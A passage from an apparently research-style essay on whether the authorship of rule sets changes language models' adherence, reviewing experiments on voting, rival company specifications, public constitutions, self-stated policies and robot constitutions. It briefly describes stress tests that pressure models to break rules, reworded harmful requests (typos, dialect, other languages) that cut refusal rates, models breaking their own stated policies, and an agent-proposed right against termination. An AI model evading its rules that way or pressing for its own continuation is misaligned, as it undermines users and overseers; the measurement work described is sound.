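The researchers tried three remedies. Asking people to think of the situation in general terms did not help. Stating some of the background facts, such as trade and alliances, reduced the differences on those facts and closely related ones but left large differences on the rest. The best remedy was to build a chance event into the story. An officer shoots the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president dies and the army takes over, and in the other both the president and the democracy survive. Since the outcome depended on where the bullet struck, people could infer little from it about the country's wealth or religion, and the differences on most placebo questions shrank considerably.

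In this case the corrections did not overturn the main result, because in every version respondents were less willing to attack a democracy. But the result of a test of author lines might not hold up after similar corrections.

All these methods can be adapted to rule sets. Researchers can ask the model placebo questions after it reads the prompt, such as how old the rules are and how strictly the company enforces them. They can state the same date and enforcement policy in every version. They can also include a chance event, for instance by saying that the company drew lots to decide whether its staff or a mixed panel would write the rules. The choice of authors would then reveal less about the company.

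Telling people that something was decided by chance can still change their other beliefs, though. In another of the experiments, Dafoe and colleagues told people that an employer gave out free childcare places by lottery. Respondents who read that they had won still had different beliefs about the employer from those who read that they had lost. The researchers suggest that winners may have inferred that there were many places, and losers that there were few. A model might likewise take a story about drawing lots as a sign that it is in an experiment, and change its behaviour.

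Some inferences should not be removed. If a model follows public rules more closely because it treats them as more legitimate, legitimacy is part of the effect Tyler's theory predicts. Researchers who told the model that both sets were equally legitimate would remove what they wanted to measure. They have to decide in advance which inferences are part of the effect of authorship and which to control for.

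### Voting on a rule or having it imposed

Economists have run experiments on people to compare identical rules with different origins. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) divided 276 students into groups of four, who played a prisoner's dilemma in changing pairs. Two cooperators earned 50 points each, and two defectors earned 40 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator earned 10, so each player earned more by defecting, whatever the other did.

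After ten rounds, each group voted on whether to introduce a fine that would lower the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 60 to 48. Cooperating with a cooperator would then pay more than defecting against one. The computer randomly decided whether the vote would count and, if not, chose at random whether to introduce the fine. The students learned whether the fine was in force and whether their vote or the computer had decided, and then played ten more rounds.

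In the next round, students cooperated 72% of the time if their group had voted in the fine and 50% if the computer had imposed it. But this comparison is unfair, because groups that vote for a fine contain more people who want one, and those people cooperate more. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore compared students who had voted the same way.

| Student's own vote | Group voted in the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
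|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% cooperated | 58% cooperated |
| Against the fine | 41% cooperated | 42% cooperated |

People who had voted for the fine cooperated 24 points more when the vote had decided the matter, but people who had voted against it behaved the same either way.

Cooperation was 55 points higher in groups that had voted the fine in than in groups that had voted it down. The researchers attributed about 4 of those points to the different mix of voters, 36 to the fine itself and 14 to the group having chosen it. The last part is the closest to an authorship effect. The other two would be confounders in a comparison of rule sets, because they come from who took part and what they decided.

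A successful vote also reveals that other members wanted the fine, which complicates the comparison. In further sessions with 148 students, the researchers told everyone whether at least two or at most two members had voted for the fine. Among supporters who knew that at least two had, 62.5% cooperated when the computer imposed it. That is still well below 82%, so knowing this accounts for only about a fifth of the effect. A comparison of whole groups with evenly split votes was less convincing. Over ten rounds, cooperation averaged 52% with the chosen fine and 44% with the imposed one, but there were only eleven such groups and the difference was not significant.

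Later results are mixed. Markussen and Tyran (2023), in *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?*, review many experiments in which people cooperated more under rules they had voted for, and a considerable number that found no benefit or even harm. In one experiment, supporters of a penalty contributed more after winning the vote, but the outvoted minority contributed so much less that there was no overall effect.

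### From voters to language models

Markussen and Tyran describe three ways in which voting can increase cooperation. Cooperative people may be more likely to vote for the rule, their votes may signal to others that they intend to cooperate, and taking part may strengthen people's motivation to comply. A model working alone has no partners whose intentions it needs to guess, so the signalling explanation doesn't apply.

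Even with the fine in force, cooperating in Dal Bó and colleagues' game paid off only if the other player was at least 94% likely to cooperate. A vote might therefore help mainly by making players more confident that others will cooperate. *The Democracy Effect* provides some support for this. It reanalyses the 2010 data, weighting each type of voter by its share of the whole population, and again finds an effect. On the figures for the first round after the vote, this weighting would reduce the gap from 22 points to about 13. But the same method showed no effect in an experiment where people were paid for their own work and did not depend on anyone else's effort. A model following a rule set is closer to this second situation.

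The people in these experiments also voted on the rules they live under. A model whose rules were written by citizens is more like someone who inherits a law from an earlier generation. *Inherited Institutions* examines whether a democratic origin still makes an institution more effective for people who had no part in the decision.

The design is still worth borrowing. Every prompt could explain that a panel of staff and citizens had voted for the rules, and that a coin toss then decided whether the vote would count. One version would add that the vote counted and put the rules in force, while the other would say that the vote did not count and a computer picked the same rules at random. Both versions include what the panel wanted, so they differ only in whether the vote had any effect.

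Researchers could also have the model vote between two rule sets in each run before telling it whether its vote counted. They would then compare only runs in which the model cast the same vote and received the same rules, because when the model votes for a rule, it may already be more inclined to follow it. An effect is plausible, since Wang and Koch found that models were more likely to adopt an answer when the prompt described it as their own. But voting on a finished text is a much smaller contribution than helping to draft it. To test the effect of drafting, researchers would have to train several models on the same final text and include the drafting work in the training of only some of them.

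### Real effects that are smaller than the band

The argument can also fail in the opposite way, when authorship matters but the gap stays inside the band. Suppose joint authorship raises adherence by three points on average, while documents and their wordings vary as in the earlier example. A randomly chosen jointly written set would then beat a randomly chosen developer-written set only about 63% of the time, and almost any single comparison would look like noise.

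An effect of that size could still be worth having. If everyday requests resembled the test cases, it would prevent 30,000 violations per million requests. But detecting it would take about 50 rule sets per process, as calculated earlier, and adding more rewordings or test cases would not reduce that number.

A company that has already paid for both documents can adopt whichever one the model follows better across several rewordings, without needing to know whether authorship caused the difference.

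The table lists the designs and the strongest claim that each can support for the model under test.

| Design | Strongest claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One rule set from each process, compared with paraphrases of one of them | The gap is larger than rewording that document would explain | Independent documents differ in more than wording |
| One rule set from each process, compared with fresh rewrites from a list of requirements | The gap is larger than one group of writers would produce from the same requirements | The writers may share habits |
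| Several rule sets from each process | Joint authorship changes adherence on average, through wording or otherwise | Expensive, and the content must be equal |
| Both rule sets rewritten by one editor | A certain share of the gap depends on wording and arrangement | The editor may change the content |
| Identical rules with different author lines and placebo lines | Naming these authors changes adherence | The line may imply other things, and it need not be true |
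| Identical rules with a vote that a coin toss can override | Stating that the vote took effect changes adherence | The story is artificial and concerns voting, not drafting |
| Identical rules used in training, with and without the model's help in drafting | Helping to draft the rules changes adherence | Requires several trained models of each kind |

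## What comparisons of differently authored rules have found

No study found so far measures the difference in adherence between two authors' versions of the same rules and compares it with the effect of rewording. The closest studies examine rules from rival companies, a constitution drawn from public votes, models' own stated policies, and robot rules written by people or by language models.

### A company's own rules and a rival's

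If authorship matters, a model might follow its own maker's rules better than a rival's. Rhodes and Singer looked for this using Claude's constitution and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. They extracted individual rules from each document and tested each one with four prompts: a direct request, a request within a scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking the rule. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the answers. A perfect score is 100, and breaking a "must" rule lowers the score about three times as much as breaking a "should" rule.

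| Model | Maker | Score on Model Spec | Score on Claude's constitution | Gap | Own-specification advantage (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 80.6 | 94.0 | 13.4 | +3.8 (−1.6 to 9.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 79.7 | 91.8 | 12.1 | +2.5 (−2.8 to 7.8) |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 66.9 | 79.2 | 12.3 | −2.7 (−7.2 to 1.8) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 63.1 | 71.2 | 8.1 | Unrelated |
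| Gemma 2 9B | Google | 66.4 | 74.8 | 8.4 | Unrelated |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 65.6 | 77.9 | 12.3 | Unrelated |

All six models scored higher on Claude's constitution, including the three whose makers wrote neither document, so its rules seem easier to follow. Rhodes and Singer treat the average gap for those three models, 9.6 points, as the difference in difficulty and subtract it. Haiku scored 13.4 points higher on Claude's constitution, which leaves an own-specification advantage of 3.8 points. GPT-4o scored 12.3 points lower on its own maker's rules, which leaves a disadvantage of 2.7 points. All three intervals include zero.

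These intervals allow for the choice of rules but not for the choice of unrelated models. Without Llama, the estimates become +5.1, +3.8 and −4.0. The gaps for the three unrelated models have a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With only three gaps, the formula for one new text gives a noise floor of 11.6 points, so a fourth unrelated model could have a gap from about −2 to 21 points. The gaps for the Claude models and GPT-4o are well inside that range.

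Subtracting points also assumes that an easier document raises every model's score by the same amount. Haiku fell 19.4 points short of a perfect score on the Model Spec and 6.0 points short on the constitution, a reduction of 69%. The reduction was 60% for Sonnet, 37% for GPT-4o and between 22% and 36% for the unrelated models. By this measure, the Claude models gain far more than the others from their own maker's document. But they were the strongest models in the comparison, and strong models may gain more from easy rules. Testing an unrelated model of similar strength would help show whether authorship or strength explains the difference.

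The choice of judge adds more uncertainty. When Rhodes and Singer had other models rescore some of the stored answers, scores rose by an average of 3.7 points under Gemini 3.7 Flash and fell by 9.8 under GPT-5.4. These shifts were uneven, so they can change the estimated advantage. Under GPT-5.4, models' scores on their own makers' rules fell by 5.9 points, while the other scores fell by 11.5. This 5.6-point difference is larger than any of the estimated advantages. It may not be due to favouritism, since the judges disagreed more about weaker models in general.

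It's also unclear whether the models had learned the documents. The GPT-4o version in the test is sixteen months older than the edition of the Model Spec, so OpenAI can't have trained it on that text. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) points out that outsiders don't know which edition, if any, shaped a given model. Rhodes and Singer therefore added GPT-5.5, which came out four months after the edition they used. On a smaller set of prompts, it broke 31.7% of the Model Spec's strictest rules, fewer than GPT-4o (41.5%) but more than the two Claude models (22–23%). A year earlier, Ahmed and colleagues had similarly found that Claude models complied with OpenAI's rules more overall than OpenAI's own models did.

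An author's style can affect which rules enter a test like this. Rhodes and Singer used a panel of language models to select rules that an assistant could follow or break in a single response. A human annotator then checked 18 rejected rules from company documents and would have kept ten. Much of a company's specification describes how the assistant behaves without stating a rule, and the panel tended to reject such passages. The extraction also dropped some qualifications, so a model that correctly applied an exception could lose points. If citizens wrote more exceptions than developers, the citizens' rules would look harder to follow for this reason alone.

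Rhodes and Singer did not measure the effect of wording. They defined a paraphrase measure but did not run it. It would compare a model's responses to three restatements of a rule in pairs, and the rule's score would be the share of pairs that agree on the features that decide compliance. This score measures consistency, so a model that broke the rule the same way all three times would get a perfect score. Calculating a null band would instead require the adherence rate under each restatement.

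Even if models clearly followed their own developer's specification better than other developers' specifications, that would not show that models follow rules better when they help write them. The fact that OpenAI wrote the Model Spec doesn't mean that GPT-4o took part. Anthropic credits Claude models with contributing to its constitution, but it also trains Claude on the text, and this comparison can't separate the effects of contributing from those of training.

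### A constitution drawn from public votes

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tested public participation more directly by training one language model on principles from the public and another on Anthropic's own constitution from that year. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on an online platform. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, except that the researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

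Moderators reduced the statements to 275, mostly by removing duplicates and unusable entries. A program then sorted the participants into two groups with similar opinions and gave each statement *s* a consensus score:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s)

Multiplying the two probabilities prevents a large group from outvoting a small one. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other support a statement, it scores 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers set the cut-off to keep 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution.

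The public and the researchers produced the result together. The researchers supplied 21 opening statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution, and merged similar proposals. They also turned every statement into a training instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Apart from the constitution, both models had the same training data, settings and number of training steps. The table shows their results on knowledge and mathematics tests and in comparisons by human raters. The last two rows are Elo ratings, which summarise how often raters preferred one model to another. An existing Claude model is fixed at zero.

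| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions (%) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Huang and colleagues call the 22-point difference in harmlessness only just significant. It means that raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a test that gives a model too little information to answer and checks whether it relies on stereotypes. Its answers to opinion polls were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, probably because it declined more often to give an opinion.

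None of these tests measures adherence, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge they had no direct way to measure. They came closest when they showed both models principles found only in the public constitution. The public model tended to agree with these principles, while the other model tended to disagree. But a model can endorse a principle and still break it. The researchers also chose these prompts to bring out differences.

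The constitutions also differed in much more than their authors. Only about half of their concepts overlapped. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on people with disabilities, so its content could explain the lower bias. The wording differed too. More than half of the public principles encourage good conduct, while Anthropic's more often discourage bad conduct. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Claude Sonnet 5 followed a coding rule far less often when it was a prohibition.

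Testing both models only on the shared concepts would remove some of the difference in content. Estimating the effect of phrasing would still require rewording at least one constitution several times and training a new model on each version.

### Noise between training runs

Chance in training can also affect scores. Two models trained on the same text can score differently if their training used different *random seeds*, numbers that determine choices such as a model's starting values and the order of its training examples.

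Huang and colleagues used the same seeds for both models and argued that any difference must then come from the constitutions. That is true of this pair of models, but the two training runs diverge as soon as the constitutions reward different answers, and a second seed might produce a larger gap, no gap or a reversed one. All nine bias scores come from the same two models, so a lucky run could have improved all nine together.

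To measure this noise, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 small language models with a billion parameters each. Ten differed only in their starting values and ten only in the order of the training data. The researchers saved and tested many checkpoints, which are copies of a model at successive stages of training. They averaged the scores from the last few checkpoints of each run and took the standard deviation of those averages across the ten runs. If Mᵢ is the average for run i, then

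seed noise = standard deviation of M₁, M₂, …, M₁₀.

The noise from data order has the same formula. Training the 20 models took 23,000 hours of processor time, about 1,150 each, and larger models would take far more.

Heineman and colleagues therefore used a substitute that needs less compute, the variation between the last checkpoints of a single run. Tests with more of this variation also tended to have more noise from seeds (R² = 0.82) and from data order (R² = 0.86). Even if R² were 1, meaning that one kind of noise predicted the other perfectly, the two could differ in size, so a researcher who uses the substitute still needs a few repeated runs to learn how their sizes compare.

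Noise varies a lot between tests. For a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, the standard deviation across the last checkpoints was 0.5% of the average score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, and 2.1% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the figures were 0.3% and 1.4%. These tests measure knowledge and reasoning during a model's initial training, so adherence after training on a constitution could be more or less noisy.

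If adherence were as noisy as the smaller model's ARC-Challenge score, a rate of 78% would have a standard deviation of 1.6 points between runs. Two models trained on the same text would then often differ by two or three points. In the running example, ten rewordings have a standard deviation of 4 points before any training noise. Adding this noise would raise the noise floor for one new text from 9.5 to 10.3 points. If training noise were as large as the spread from wording, the floor would be 13.4 points.

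An experiment with one trained model per text would need 11 models, one for each of the developer's ten rewordings and one for the jointly written set. The null band would be valid, because every score would include the noise of one training run. But the researchers couldn't tell how much of the spread came from wording and how much from training. To separate the two, they could train three models on each rewording with different seeds, which would take 30 training runs, not counting any on the jointly written set. Averaging over checkpoints takes little extra compute, but it smooths only the fluctuations within a run and leaves any lasting effect of the seed.

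Putting the rules in the prompt avoids this noise, so it's the better starting point for any question that doesn't depend on training.

### Policies that models state for themselves

*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) measures how well models keep to policies they state themselves, but does not compare this with how well they follow rules written by others. Four models described their policies on 45 kinds of harmful request, such as copyright infringement and risky financial advice. For each kind, the models answered five questions about what they do by default, when they refuse, when they comply, whether the phrasing of a request matters, and how they would sum up their policy in a sentence. Another language model classified each policy as absolute refusal, refusal with conditions, or refusal that also depends on how the user frames the request.

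Mittal then tested the models in new conversations without showing them their stated policies. The consistency score is the share of responses that match the model's stated policy, averaged over the 45 kinds of request. The whole study covers 47,496 responses.

| Model | Policies of absolute refusal (of 45) | Consistency score | Harmful requests refused (%) | Reworded harmful requests refused (%) |
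|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 0.800 | 94 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0.545 | 67 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0.294 | 66 | 14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 0.245 | 56 | 19 |

DeepSeek's stated policy, for example, was to always refuse requests for religious proselytizing, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked. It broke this policy in all ten test cases. The high score for o4-mini excludes 13 kinds of request for which its stated policy was too vague to classify, often because its response didn't describe a policy. Counting those as failures would lower its score to about 0.57.

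Mittal did not compare the models' own policies with rules written by anyone else. Swapping policies between models would add that comparison but tell us little, because all 14,072 recorded violations came from clearly harmful requests, and every type of policy predicts a refusal for those. For example, scoring Llama's behaviour against GPT-4.1's policies would not change the predictions for these requests. The scores therefore depend mainly on how often each model refuses harmful requests and very little on what its policies say.

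The study reworded the requests but not the policies. Refusals fell by between 19 and 52 percentage points when the requests contained typos, used dialect or were in another language. These changes are much larger than a paraphrase of a rule, and they don't show how adherence would vary if a policy were phrased differently. The judging is also flawed, because the judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, is one of the four models under test, although Mittal describes it as external to them. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with 87% of DeepSeek's classifications of the policies.

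A low score may also mean that a model describes itself badly, not that it fails to follow rules. Researchers could test whether it fails to follow rules by putting its stated policy in its system prompt, then replacing that policy with one that requires the same conduct but comes from another model or a person.

Some rules that models write are unsuitable for adherence tests. In *Can AI agents make law?*, the proposed constitutions included a right to self-determination and protection against arbitrary termination. Rules like these mostly bind the people who run the agents, so an agent cannot follow or break them.

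### Robot rules written by people and by language models

The largest collection of differently authored rules is in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which compares 339 constitutions for robots, all tested with Gemini 1.5 Pro. People wrote some of them, and a language model generated others, either directly or from images. Many are versions that a program merged or amended. The paper measures how often the model's safety judgments agree with people's, averaged over ordinary prompts and adversarial ones designed to mislead it.

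The best constitution, which had been merged and amended, reached 84.3%. The model without a constitution reached 51.2%, but it answered a different and vaguer question, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Longer constitutions tended to do better, and the best one had about 300,000 characters. Its advantage could come from its length, its content or the amending process. Selection also inflates the top score, because the best of 339 equally good texts would be expected to score nearly three standard deviations above their average by chance.

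Agreement with people is also different from adherence. If a constitution contained a bad rule, a model could agree with people more often by ignoring it.

Even so, the collection has many documents from each kind of author, which the other studies lack. Researchers could compare human-written and generated constitutions of similar length to see whether the difference between the two kinds is large relative to the variation within each. They would have to treat versions amended from the same original as one family, because they share much of their text. That would leave far fewer than 339 independent documents, but probably still more than the single document per author in the comparisons of company rules and public principles.
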